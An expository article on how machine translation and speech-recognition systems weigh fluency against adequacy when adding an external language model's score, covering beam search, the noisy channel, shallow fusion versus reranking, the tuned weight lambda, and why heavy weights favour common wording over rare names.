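# Fluency versus adequacy when language-model scores choose among translation and speech-recognition outputs

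## How translation and speech systems choose among candidate sentences

Machine translation turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another, and automatic speech recognition turns a recording into written words. Both start from a source, the input whose meaning the output must keep. Neither task has one obvious answer, because translators disagree about how to render the same sentence, and the same stretch of sound can fit both "a tax on fuel" and "attacks on fuel". So the systems propose many candidate sentences, or hypotheses, score each one, and output the one with the best score.

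In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM treated every sentence in one language as a possible translation of every sentence in the other. The task was then to assign a sensible probability to each pair. Given "President Lincoln was a good lawyer", the French sentence "Le président Lincoln était un bon avocat" should get a relatively large probability, while a French sentence about brushing one's teeth in the morning should get a tiny but nonzero one.

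### Searching for the best-scoring sentence

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the standard translation system as a neural network that writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the source and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives p(y|x), the probability of the whole output y given the source x. The model that computes p(y|x), for text or speech, is the system's main model.

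No computer can score every possible sentence, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens. The fastest shortcut, greedy search, takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Jurafsky and Martin show how this fails with a toy vocabulary of two words, *yes* and *ok*. As a first word, *yes* has probability 0.5 and *ok* has 0.4, so greedy search writes *yes*. The most probable word after *yes* is another *yes*, with probability 0.4, while a second *ok* follows the first with probability 0.7. The sentence "yes yes" therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "ok ok" has 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so greedy search misses the more probable sentence.

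Beam search guards against this by keeping the k best partial sentences at each step, where k is called the beam width. Suppose a system is translating the Spanish sentence "Llegó la bruja verde" ("The green witch arrived") with a beam width of two. After one step, the search holds *the* and *arrived*. *Arrived* is a plausible first word because the Spanish sentence starts with its verb. The search then extends both with every word in the vocabulary, scores the results, and keeps the best two, *the green* and *the witch*. *Arrived* drops out because none of its English continuations scores high enough. When a sentence reaches its end marker, the search sets it aside and continues with the others until it has k finished sentences.

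Translation systems generally use beam widths between 5 and 10. The finished hypotheses, ranked by score, form an n-best list, where n is the number of hypotheses. The system can output the top one or pass the list to a second program, which rescores the sentences and may choose a different one.

Systems add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to handle. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the toy example, "ok ok" scores −0.916 + (−0.357) = −1.273 nats and "yes yes" scores −0.693 + (−0.916) = −1.609. Log probabilities are never above zero, and the candidate with the score nearer zero is preferred. The gap here is 0.336 nats, which corresponds to a probability ratio of 1.4, the same as 0.28 divided by 0.20. A gap of 2.3 nats corresponds to a ratio of about ten to one, and 6.9 nats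 to about a thousand to one. One very unlikely word can therefore lower a sentence's score more than several slightly unlikely words together.

When the output is wrong, either the search or the score may be at fault. Brown and colleagues tell which by comparing the score of the wrong output with the score of the sentence a translator had in mind. If the translator's sentence scores higher, the search missed it. If the wrong output scores higher, the models are at fault, and a more thorough search would not help. Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, ran tests of this kind on IBM's French-to-English system and attributed only 5% of its errors to the search. In nearly all the rest, the scoring formula had ranked some other sentence above a competent human's translation.

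### What a language model adds

A language model gives p(y), the probability of a sentence as text, without comparing it to a source. It too works word by word, estimating how probable each word is after the words before it. In 1990 these estimates came from counts. A trigram model, for instance, estimated the probability of a word after the previous two from how often each three-word sequence occurred in a large body of text. Brown and colleagues conceded that such models were linguistically simple-minded, but they were easy to build and had worked well in speech recognition.

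One of their experiments tested p(y) by itself. They took 38 English sentences of fewer than 11 words, cut each into separate words, and used a trigram model to choose the most probable order. The model restored 24 of the sentences exactly (63%). For another 8 it chose a different order with the same meaning, such as "Let me mention some of the disadvantages now" where the original began with "Now". The other 6 were garbled. For example, "In our organization research has two missions" became "In our missions research organization has two", which keeps every original word but loses the meaning. They had no doubt that the results would have been worse for longer sentences.

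The model had an easy job there, since someone had already supplied the right words. In translation the words are in question too.

Language models were attractive despite these limits because their training data was easier to get. To learn how French corresponds to English, a system needs pairs of sentences that translate each other. Brown and colleagues got about three million pairs from the Canadian parliament, which by law keeps its proceedings in both languages. For the language model they needed only English text, which they could get in computer-readable form from many sources. Speech recognition has the same imbalance, because someone has to transcribe a recording before a system can learn from it.

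The imbalance persisted after the statistical systems. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) trained one language model on 193 million English news sentences and another on 260 million German ones, without translations. In *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) observe that speech recognisers which learn the whole task from recordings and transcripts cannot use large collections of plain text unless a designer adds a separate language model, called an external language model.

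### The noisy channel

The early systems had a principled way to use p(y), based on an analogy from communication engineering. A sender puts a message into a noisy channel, a garbled version comes out, and the receiver works out the likeliest original. Choi (2017), in *Machine Translation*, a set of lecture slides, quotes a 1947 letter in which Warren Weaver imagined that an article in Russian was "really written in English" and that his task was to decode it. Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer (1983), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*, treated speech recognition as decoding in this sense, with statistical models of how people produce speech. The IBM group later did the same for translation, treating the French sentence as if it had been written in English and the channel had turned it into French.

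Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, then gives

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The source x is the same for every hypothesis, so p(x) cannot affect which one wins. That leaves

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The system looks for the y that makes the product p(x|y) p(y) largest or, in logarithms, the one with the largest sum log p(x|y) + log p(y). The model of p(x|y) is the channel model; the IBM papers call it the translation model.

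Berger and colleagues used the formula's translation model to make the English words express the ideas of the French, and its language model to make those words a grammatical sentence. These properties were later called adequacy, which p(x|y) scores, and fluency, which p(y) scores. In the fuel example, the recording fits "a tax on fuel" and "attacks on fuel" about equally well, so p(x|y) hardly separates them, and the choice depends on which phrase is more common in the text used to train the language model. A translation that leaves out half the source sentence may still read well and score well on p(y), but p(x|y) should fall steeply because nothing in the output accounts for the missing half.

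Both factors are estimates, so they may not measure what they should. IBM's translation model, trained on parliamentary debates, gave *bravo* as the most probable French word for *hear*, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The language-model score p(y) measures how probable a sentence is, which depends as much on what people often write about as on correct syntax.

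The split also limits what the language model can do. Blackwood, de Gispert and Byrne (2010), in *Fluency Constraints for Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding of Statistical Machine Translation Lattices*, call the language model, p(y), the closest thing to a "fluency component" in the original formula, and point out that it affects only candidates to which the translation model already assigns high probability. It can favour the more fluent of the hypotheses in the search, but it cannot add a fluent one if there are none.

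Candide applied the formula in two stages that resemble current practice. A fast, coarse pair of models built a ranked list of the 140 best English candidates. The system then added variants that differed from these by a single word, and ranked the enlarged set again with slower, better models.

Neural translation systems no longer score adequacy and fluency separately, so neither score can be inspected or replaced on its own. The encoder-decoder network that Jurafsky and Martin describe learns p(y|x) directly from sentence pairs. Its encoder turns the source into a numerical representation, which its decoder uses to generate the output. The decoder also learns which sentences are likely in the output language regardless of the source, and researchers call this learned preference the internal language model. Adding an external language model therefore adds a second fluency score to a model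 that already contains one. Bayes' theorem no longer determines how much the added score should count, so in practice people set a weight for it.

### Measuring adequacy and fluency

Adequacy and fluency entered the field as ratings by human judges. In the early 1990s, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) wanted to measure the progress of three very different translation projects it was funding, including Candide. According to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994), the first attempt, in 1992, used panels of professional translators who graded the output as if a human had written it. It was hard to find enough experts for a week at a time, and they struggled to agree.

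The replacement needed only literate English speakers as judges. For adequacy, they compared the machine's output with a professional translation split into fragments, mostly shorter than a sentence, and rated how much of the information in each fragment appeared in the output. For fluency, they rated whether each sentence of the output was good English, without seeing a correct translation. Both ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the organisers rescaled them to between 0 and 1. In January 1994, thirty judges made 13,316 adequacy judgments and 6,744 fluency judgments.

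The present meanings of adequacy and fluency follow from this. Adequacy is how fully and correctly the output conveys the source, and fluency is how natural and grammatical the output is, judged without the source. Like a language model, a fluency judge in 1994 scored a sentence without anything to compare it with.

In the 1993 round, Candide scored higher than Systran, a commercial system that some considered the best in the world, on fluency (0.580 to 0.540) but lower on adequacy (0.670 to 0.743). The 1992 scores had the same pattern. These results show that the more fluent output can be the less faithful one. They cannot show what p(y) contributed, because the two systems differed in far more than the use of a language model.

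Human raters only partly separate fluency from adequacy. Blackwood and colleagues note that raters tend to judge less fluent translations as less adequate, perhaps because bad grammar makes readers more critical. Jurafsky and Martin add that raters without translation expertise find the distinction difficult and need training examples.

Because human judgment is slow and expensive, developers mostly rely on automatic scores. The usual score for speech is word error rate (WER), which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One wrong word in a ten-word recording gives a WER of 10%.

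BLEU, long the usual metric for translation, counts how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also appear in a human reference translation. It combines the proportions for the four lengths into one score, usually out of 100, and lowers the score if the output is too short. It does not measure whether a mismatched word changes the meaning.

Language models improve results on these measures. When Yee and colleagues used one to rescore lists of 50 German-to-English hypotheses in 2019, BLEU rose from 34.5 to 36.0, even though their main translation model was already neural and had learned English from the translations in its training data. Since then, researchers have begun to use large language models in the same way, particularly for speech, as Peyghan and colleagues describe. These models learn likely wording from far more text than any trigram model, but as external scorers they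 still score the sentence without the source, so they can favor likely wording that changes the meaning.

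## Adding a language model's score, with a worked example

Most systems that use an external language model add its score to the main model's. For each hypothesis y, the system computes

score(y) = log p(y|x) + λ log p_LM(y)

and outputs the hypothesis with the highest total. The main model supplies p(y|x) and the external language model supplies p_LM(y). The number λ (lambda) is the language-model weight. At λ = 0 the external model has no influence, and at λ = 1 a nat of its score counts as much as a nat of the main model's.

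In *An Analysis of Incorporating an External Language Model into a Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Kannan, Wu and colleagues (2017) used this formula for speech recognition at Google. They tuned λ by trying several values on recordings set aside for the purpose and keeping the one that worked best. They also added a coverage term, which lowers the score of transcripts that skip part of the recording.

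Developers have to tune λ because Bayes' theorem does not give its value when the main model already contains an internal language model. If the internal and external language models gave every sentence the same probability, the total would count that probability 1 + λ times. Peyghan and colleagues describe the sum as a heuristic with no clear basis in probability theory.

### Reranking and shallow fusion

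A system can apply the formula after the search or during it. In reranking, which speech researchers call rescoring, the search finishes first and produces an n-best list. The language model then scores each complete sentence on the list, and the system adds the weighted score to the main model's score and chooses the sentence with the highest total.

Shallow fusion uses the language model during the search. Whenever the search considers extending a partial sentence by one token, it adds λ times the language model's log probability for that token to the main model's log probability. It then uses these combined scores to decide which partial sentences to keep.

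Kannan and colleagues compared reranking with shallow fusion on recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text. Both reduced errors, but shallow fusion reduced them more. They attribute the difference to beam search, which may drop the correct beginning of a sentence early, so that the correct sentence never gets onto the list to be reranked. Suppose the speaker says "a tax on fuel" and the beam width is two. If the main model ranks "attacks" and "attack" above "a tax" after the first few sounds, the search discards "a tax", and reranking can't recover it. With shallow fusion, the language model's score might have lifted "a tax" into the top two in time.

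Futami and Kawahara (2026) found the same result in a direct comparison, reported in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They trained a recogniser on audiobook recordings and tested it on corporate earnings calls, using an external language model trained on the text of such calls. Without the language model, the word error rate was 11.2%. Reranking, which could choose only among the five best hypotheses, lowered it to 9.8%, and shallow fusion with the same language model lowered it to 9.1%.

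Longer lists contain more good transcripts. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, measured the effect, again on audiobook recordings. The recogniser's greedy output had a WER of 6.02%. Using the correct transcript to pick the best of 16 candidates for each recording would give 4.44%, and picking the best of 128 would give 3.53%. Researchers call such a figure the oracle WER. A reranker choosing from those 128 candidates could therefore remove at most about 40% of the greedy output's errors.

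Finding the good candidates is harder. Novosad tried eleven scoring methods that relied on the recogniser's own outputs and acoustic features, and none brought a statistically significant improvement. Adding scores from RoBERTa, a language model trained on text, reduced WER from 5.96% to 5.42% on a separate test set. That gain of 0.54 points is small next to the 2.49 points that perfect choices would have brought on the first set.

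Reranking a fixed list also has an advantage, because it can only output sentences that the main model proposed, however strongly the language model prefers another. Shallow fusion has no such limit. Toshniwal, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition*, found signs that this can do harm in Google's recogniser. Shallow fusion lowered the top output's WER from 5.6% to 5.3% on voice searches and from 4.0% to 3.7% on dictation. But the oracle WER of the eight-best lists rose from 2.2% to 2.4% and from 1.5% to 1.6%, respectively. They suggest, but did not test, that fusion may pull poor transcripts into the beam when the language model heavily favours them. The differences are small, but the explanation fits the way fusion works.

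Shallow fusion also takes more computing time than reranking. Futami and Kawahara's recogniser needed 0.40 seconds of computing per second of audio. Reranking raised that to 0.41 and shallow fusion to 0.49, because fusion runs the language model at every step of the search. Both methods must keep the language model in memory, which increased their system from 1.4 billion parameters to 2.4 billion.

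Fusion is also harder when the two models split words into different tokens, because the language model cannot score the token that the main model has just proposed. Delayed fusion solves this by adding the language model's score only once a word is complete. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and Speech* that reranking is a special case of delayed fusion in which the score is added only once the sentence is complete.

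### The weight at which the choice flips

This example and its numbers are invented. A speaker says "the appeal was lodged by Ms Nilsen yesterday". The recogniser proposes that sentence and a rival with "Nelson" in place of "Nilsen". The names sound similar, but the recording fits "Nilsen" better, and the main model gives the "Nilsen" sentence 20 times the probability of its rival, a margin of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats.

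The language model has no access to the recording. Nelson is a far more common name in its training text, so it gives the Nelson sentence 1,000 times the probability of the Nilsen one, a margin of 6.9 nats. The difference between the two total scores is

score(Nilsen) − score(Nelson) = 3.0 − 6.9λ

Nilsen wins while this is positive. It reaches zero at λ = 3.0/6.9 = 0.43, and beyond that Nelson wins.

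| λ | Main model's margin for Nilsen (nats) | Weighted language-model margin for Nelson (nats) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | Nilsen, by 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.07 | Nilsen, by 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.45 | Nelson, by 0.45 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.9 | Nelson, by 3.9 |

Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the name of the person who lodged the appeal in the selected transcript, even though the recording and both models' probabilities stay the same.

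Working in odds gives the same answer. Multiplying the language model's log probabilities by λ raises its odds to the power λ, so odds of 1,000 to 1 become about 8 to 1 at λ = 0.3 and about 32 to 1 at λ = 0.5. The main model's odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the other output, so that output is chosen at λ = 0.3 but not at λ = 0.5.

The general rule covers any two hypotheses on which the models disagree. If the main model prefers one by M nats and the language model prefers the other by L nats, the choice flips at

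λ = M / L

which is the main model's margin divided by the language model's. Where both models prefer the same hypothesis, no positive weight changes the outcome.

Developers usually want the flip. In the earlier example, the speaker says "a tax on fuel". Suppose both phrases reach the list, and the main model scores "attacks on fuel" slightly higher, by 1.2 to 1, or 0.18 nats, while the language model scores "a tax on fuel" higher by 10 to 1, or 2.3 nats. The flip point is 0.18/2.3 = 0.08, so any weight above 0.08 corrects the mistake. Such a small weight is enough because the main model scored the two phrases almost equally.

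Any weight between 0.08 and 0.43 would get both recordings right. But a system normally uses one λ for every sentence, and the weight at which the choice flips differs from one pair of hypotheses to the next. Tuning finds the λ that gets the most words right overall. If the tuning recordings contain many phrases like "a tax on fuel" and few names like Nilsen, that λ may well turn Nilsen into Nelson.

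Shallow fusion makes the same comparison mid-sentence, when the search reaches the name. If several common surnames outscore Nilsen at that step, the search may drop Nilsen altogether. After reranking with too high a weight, the correct sentence is no longer ranked first, but it is still on the list, so a lower weight or a different scorer could recover it.

### What the added score gained

Kannan and colleagues trained their Google Voice Search recogniser on about 15 million spoken queries and their transcripts, whereas the best language models of the time were trained on a billion words or more. Voice searches contain many rare phrases, and the group reasoned that the transcripts might include too few of them.

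On the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, shallow fusion cut the test WER by a third, from 10.3% to 6.9%. The best language model was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the sentence so far. Models based on counts of short word or letter sequences gave 7.6% and 7.7%.

On Voice Search, the neural language model reduced the word error rate by less, from 7.7% to 7.0%. The recogniser had far more recordings to learn from, so its internal language model was already strong. Google's existing language model, built from counts of word sequences, reached only 7.2% in shallow fusion, and it took up 80 gigabytes compared with the neural model's 1.1. Rescoring the neural model's output with the 80-gigabyte model brought no further improvement.

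An external language model can help with rare words if its training text contains them. If the language model in the Nilsen example had been trained on court reports that often mention Ms Nilsen, it might have given the other candidate the higher score. Kannan and colleagues chose the *Wall Street Journal* task partly because they had plenty of text from the same newspaper, which made a mismatch between the language model and the recordings less likely.

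The match also mattered in translation. Gulcehre, Firat and colleagues introduced and named shallow fusion for neural translation in *On Using Monolingual Corpora in Neural Machine Translation* (2015). For each new word, the translation model proposed the best extensions of the current hypotheses, and the program rescored them with the weighted sum. They trained their language models mainly on newswire and searched for the best weight in the low range of 0.001 to 0.1.

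Shallow fusion did little to improve translation in Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments. BLEU on the 2014 test set went from 18.64 to 18.66 for Turkish to English. It rose from 23.61 to 23.69 for German and from 21.89 to 22.18 for Czech, but fell from 17.36 to 16.42 for Chinese text messages and chat. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the drop on Chinese to the difference in style between text messages and agency news. The language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 224 on the Chinese task and 78 on the German and Czech tasks.

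Their larger gains came from deep fusion, which feeds the language model's internal state into the translation model and trains a small controller to adjust the strength of that signal for each word, whereas shallow fusion applies the same λ to every word. Deep fusion raised the Turkish score to 20.56. They explained the need for a controller with an example from Chinese, which has no words that correspond to the English articles *a* and *the*, so a language model is a good guide to where they belong. For nouns, they warned that it may be better to ignore the language model, since it could keep the system from choosing the correct translation. The same concern applies to the surname in the Nilsen example.

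*Simple Fusion* (Stahlberg, Cross and Stoyanov, 2018) also found little gain from shallow fusion when it tested four language pairs. Three gained between 0.05 and 0.16 BLEU points with a single translation model. The fourth, Estonian to English, kept the same score, as one would expect if tuning had set the language model's weight to zero. The paper's own method worked better. It held the language model fixed and added its score while the translation model was still training, so that training could focus the translation model on the source sentence. The largest gain was 2.36 BLEU points, from Xhosa to English with four models combined.

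External scores were not always so weak in translation. Yee and colleagues gained 1.5 BLEU points from reranking in 2019.

By then, though, translation researchers had another use for text in a single language. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, reasoned that the decoder already acts as a language model, so they trained it on the extra text. To improve a German-to-English system, for instance, one translates ordinary English sentences into German with a second system and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. This method, called back-translation, adds no external score, so there is no λ to tune.

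Stahlberg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that neural translation systems typically use monolingual text through back-translation. In their English-to-Turkish tests, quality rose until there were eight artificial sentence pairs for every real one, and fell slightly beyond that.

### External language models in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognition still regularly uses separate language models, often because a recogniser has to work on a subject with few recordings but plenty of text, such as the earnings calls in Futami and Kawahara's work. Their recogniser was built on a large language model, LLaMA 3.2 with a billion parameters, and adding an external language model's score still improved it.

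Futami and Kawahara also tried to avoid running a second model. They fine-tuned the same large language model on earnings-call text and added the resulting parameter changes to the recogniser's parameters. The merged system was as fast as the original, but its WER was 10.6%, worse than the 9.1% from shallow fusion. Combining merging with shallow fusion gave 8.9%.

Schmitt and colleagues compared shallow fusion with the now popular alternative of training a large language model to take in speech directly. They used Qwen2 models of three sizes in both roles. With the largest model, shallow fusion had a WER of 5.73% on test recordings like the recogniser's training data, against 6.05% for the integrated system. On a public set of eight benchmarks with more varied recordings, the integrated system did better, averaging 10.29% against 11.06%. Its advantage was mainly on material unlike the training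 data, such as meetings and earnings calls. Schmitt and colleagues could not yet explain the reversal.

The approach needs very little equipment, so it is attractive for languages with few recordings. In *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR*, Ankeli, Luqman and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical speech in Hausa, a West African language with about 94 million speakers. They collected 19,421 sentences from the health pages of two news services and trained a model that predicts each word from the previous three. Training took 2.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the model took up 16.76 megabytes.

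Ten speakers read 25 medical sentences each. Shallow fusion cut the WER on these recordings from 29.56% to 23.55%. A language model trained on general Hausa text reached 23.96%, so most of the gain did not depend on medical text.

The tuned value of λ was 0.8, four times the 0.2 that Toshniwal and colleagues arrived at for English telephone conversations. One likely reason is that the Hausa recogniser has no decoder that predicts each token from the ones before it, so the external model has more to contribute. In the Nilsen example, a weight of 0.2 would reduce the language model's odds against Nilsen to 4 to 1, and the system would easily keep the correct name. At 0.8 the odds would be about 250 to 1, and the main model would have to favour Nilsen by more than that to keep it.

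Ankeli and colleagues also counted how often the system missed medical terms. The share missed fell from 48% to about 31% for medicines and treatments, but rose from 56.7% to 57.5% for anatomy, or one more miss in 120 mentions. They suggest that anatomical terms were scarce in the health articles and sound like everyday Hausa words. The count covers only terms the speakers said, so it would not include a medicine the system inserted by mistake. Ankeli and colleagues recommend the system for transcripts that a person will check, and advise against unsupervised clinical use.

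## Why a heavy language-model weight favours common wording

In the Nilsen example, an external language model with a weight of 0.5 reversed the ranking of a main model that had favoured the correct name by 20 to 1. Those odds reflected both the sound and the main model's internal language model. If Nelson was also the more common name in the training transcripts, the internal model had already shifted the odds towards Nelson before the external model was applied.

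### Counting one preference twice

Bayes' theorem separates the two parts of the main model's score:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p_int(y)

Here p(x|y) measures how well the source fits the hypothesis, and p_int(y) is the internal language model. Adding λ times the external model's log probability is the same as multiplying by that model's probability raised to the power λ. The system therefore ranks hypotheses by

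p(x|y) p_int(y) p_LM(y)^λ

If the two language models agree, one symbol, p(y), can stand for both, and the expression becomes

p(x|y) p(y)^(1+λ)

In Bayes' theorem the exponent of p(y) is 1. Here it is 1.5 at λ = 0.5 and 2 at λ = 1.

Taking the (1+λ)th root of p(x|y) p(y)^(1+λ) gives p(x|y)^(1/(1+λ)) p(y) and does not change which hypothesis ranks first. At λ = 0.5 the exponent on p(x|y) is two thirds, so adding the extra score has the same effect as reducing the weight on log p(x|y) by a third. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023) make this point about recognisers at Apple in *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They add that developers can tune only the external language model's weight, because the internal one's weight is implicit in the main model.

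Suppose that the sound of the recording favours Nilsen by 10,000 to 1 and the internal language model favours Nelson by 500 to 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the main model's odds of 20 to 1 for Nilsen. At a weight of 0.5, the external model contributes odds of about 32 to 1 for Nelson, so Nelson wins by about 1.6 to 1.

If the external model had replaced the internal one, Nilsen would still have led by 10 to 1, even with the external model's full odds of 1,000 to 1 for Nelson. Nelson wins only because the two language models' odds multiply to 500 × 32, or about 16,000 to 1, which exceeds the recording's 10,000 to 1 for Nilsen.

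The exponent 1+λ is exact only when the two models give every sentence the same probability, which in practice they don't. The factorisation is also an idealisation. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* that both factors depend on the same network parameters, so nobody can read the internal language model directly out of the recogniser.

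Tuned weights provide some evidence of double counting. In *Improving Language Model Integration for Neural Machine Translation*, Herold, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-German system on about 200,000 sentence pairs from scientific talks and tuned it for news. When they simply added the external language model, the best weight was only 0.15. The best weight rose to 0.5 once they also subtracted an estimate of the internal language model. One would expect this if the low weight had been a compromise because part of the external score repeated what the main model already contained. *Document-Level Language Models for Machine Translation* (2023) likewise argues that direct fusion "overvalues the source-agnostic probabilities".

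Translation researchers can often avoid the problem by using back-translation, which beat every form of fusion on all four tasks in Herold and colleagues' tests. In speech recognition, shallow fusion and n-best rescoring still dominate, according to Novosad.

### Rare words and important words

The language model's margin between two candidate words is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities in that context, so it depends only on how common each word is there, not on how much the choice affects the meaning. If *said* is 20 times as probable as *stated* at some point in a sentence, the margin is 3.0 nats, although choosing the wrong word hardly matters. If *Nelson* is 1,000 times as probable as *Nilsen*, the margin is 6.9 nats, and the wrong choice refers to a different person.

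A heavy language-model weight often counts against names and exact figures because they are rare in text. The round number 4,300 appears far more often than 4,317, so the model gives the exact number a lower probability. Correct statements can also be improbable. "Man bites dog" is less probable as text than "dog bites man", though it is more newsworthy. The language-model score also does not account for how serious a mistake would be for the reader.

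The language model's preference for common wording matters more when the source evidence for rare words is weak, as it tends to be in speech. Lei and colleagues explain that a recogniser learns pronunciation from recordings paired with transcripts. Rare words seldom occur in these, and the recogniser learns the sound of unusually spelled ones poorly. A rare name can therefore lower the language-model weight at which the choice flips, both by making the main model's margin small and by making the language model's margin large.

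*Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) reports how often a speech recogniser gets rare words wrong. It groups words by frequency, with "common" words making up half of all running words, "medium" words the next 49%, and "rare" words the last 1%. On the test recordings, the recogniser substituted a wrong word for 3.5% of all words, but it misrecognised 58.8% of the rare ones. These figures were measured before any language model corrected the output, so the external model did not cause the errors.

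Tuning λ for the lowest overall word error rate does little to protect rare words, because a group that makes up 1% of the words can't change that rate much.

A language model need not be bad for names. Lei and colleagues used one optimised for names, and in a test on virtual-assistant requests they also adapted it to each user's personal vocabulary. The word error rate on those requests, many of which contain names, fell from 8.33% to 3.63%. On dictated sentences, the language model reduced the error rate by less, from 4.18% to 3.30%.

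A text-based scorer can also favour rare words. *Improving accuracy of rare words for RNN-Transducer through unigram shallow fusion* (2020) describes a simple one that gives a fixed bonus to words that are rare in the recogniser's training transcripts, such as "highlife" and "fission". The list can hold about 200,000 words in roughly a megabyte. The bonus significantly improved recognition of rare words without harming results on the general test set. It is crude because it ignores context, but it shows that text-based scoring does not have to penalise rare words, as the usual score does.

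### When the preceding words explain away the source

This section has so far assumed that the main model, to which the language model is added, fairly measures how well an output matches the source. But the main model has a problem of its own, which researchers call explaining away. The term comes from reasoning about causes. If a lawn is wet, either rain or a sprinkler could be the cause, and learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely.

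A translation or speech model predicts each token from the source and the tokens already written. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) describes how neural models tend to rely too much on the written tokens when these are highly predictive, and to neglect the source. The translation can then be fluent but not adequate.

Suppose a speaker says "ladies and children first", and the recogniser has written "ladies and" so far. In its training data "gentlemen" nearly always came next, so it gives "gentlemen" a probability of 0.99 almost regardless of the sound. The wrong word then has a negative log-probability of only 0.01 nats. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so "children" can have a probability of at most 0.01, which is a negative log-probability of at least 4.6 nats. A channel model would score the recording given the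 words "ladies and gentlemen", and that score would reflect the mismatch.

The main model already accepts predictable continuations, such as "gentlemen" after "ladies and", with little support from the source. Adding an external language model makes this worse, because it gives its highest scores to the same continuations.

Papers on translation usually trace the idea to *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models* (Klein and Manning, 2002), which studied part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The paper describes a hypothesised fault called label bias, in which one label almost determines the next, so the model can ignore the current word and "still stumble onward with high conditional probability".

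Klein and Manning's own data showed the opposite. The words predicted the labels so well that the model in effect ignored the neighbouring labels. They named this error observation bias. In "All the indexes dove", the word *All* should get the label "predeterminer", for a word that comes before a determiner such as *the*. But *the* is a determiner whatever precedes it, so the model was not penalised for labelling *All* a determiner too, which is its most common label. When Klein and Manning hid the words that can have only one label, the error rate fell from 10.8% to 9.5%.

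Their paper supports the idea that the input that predicts more sharply can crowd out the other, but it doesn't establish which input that will be. The claim that translation models lean towards the preceding words needs its own evidence.

*The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of a direct model, one that scores p(y|x), leaving out key information. For a Chinese sentence that a human translator rendered as "this is the current focus of police investigation", the model wrote "these are present at the current police", omitting the investigation. In a summarising task, a sentence about the EU helping Indonesia in "coping with the spread of avian influenza" became an offer of cooperation "in avian flu". Neither output involved an external language model, so such omissions can occur even when the language-model weight λ is 0. These few examples cannot establish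 that explaining away was the cause, since a weakly trained model can drop words for other reasons.

Adding an external language model to the direct model left BLEU on Chinese-to-English translation unchanged at 23.33. In the summarising task, Yu and colleagues report that results got worse as they increased the language model's weight. In inflecting German nouns, where the system outputs a single word form, the language model raised accuracy from 87.68% to 90.31%, but it made no difference for German verbs.

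Yee and colleagues suggest that reranking limits the damage because it can choose only from a list of candidates. In their German-to-English tests, reranking gained 1.5 BLEU points, while using the language model during the search gained 0.9. Kannan and colleagues found the reverse in speech recognition.

The evidence for their explanation is weaker than it looks. The reranked lists held 50 candidates, while the search generally kept only five. On the 2016 test set, where they also reranked lists of five, reranking gained 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 during the search. Most of the advantage may therefore come from having more candidates. *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020) noted that modern neural sequence models still had the underlying problem.

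### Language models from another domain

Given the same recording and language-model weight, a speech recogniser may well output "attacks on fuel" if its language model was trained on war reporting and "a tax on fuel" if it was trained on budget news.

The internal language model has such preferences as well. Meng and colleagues describe it as characterising the data that the recogniser trained on, and the survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) warns that a recogniser's scores depend strongly on the language of that data. If the recogniser learned from one domain and the external model from another, the ranking becomes

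p(x|y) p_train(y) p_target(y)^λ

Because the exponent on p_train(y) is always 1, a developer has to raise λ to overcome an internal preference for the wrong domain's phrases. This also gives the external model more weight relative to the recording. The system then gets the new domain's common phrases right but becomes more likely to miss its rare ones.

Meng and colleagues' results at Microsoft fit this account. They trained recognisers on 30,000 hours of speech and compared shallow fusion with a version that subtracts the internal language model's score. The subtraction cut word errors by up to 6.8% on recordings like the training data and by up to 15.5% on audiobooks, which differed from it. McDermott, Sak and Variani at Google had already found, in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (2020), that a similar correction beat shallow fusion for a recogniser trained on YouTube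 audio and tested on voice searches.

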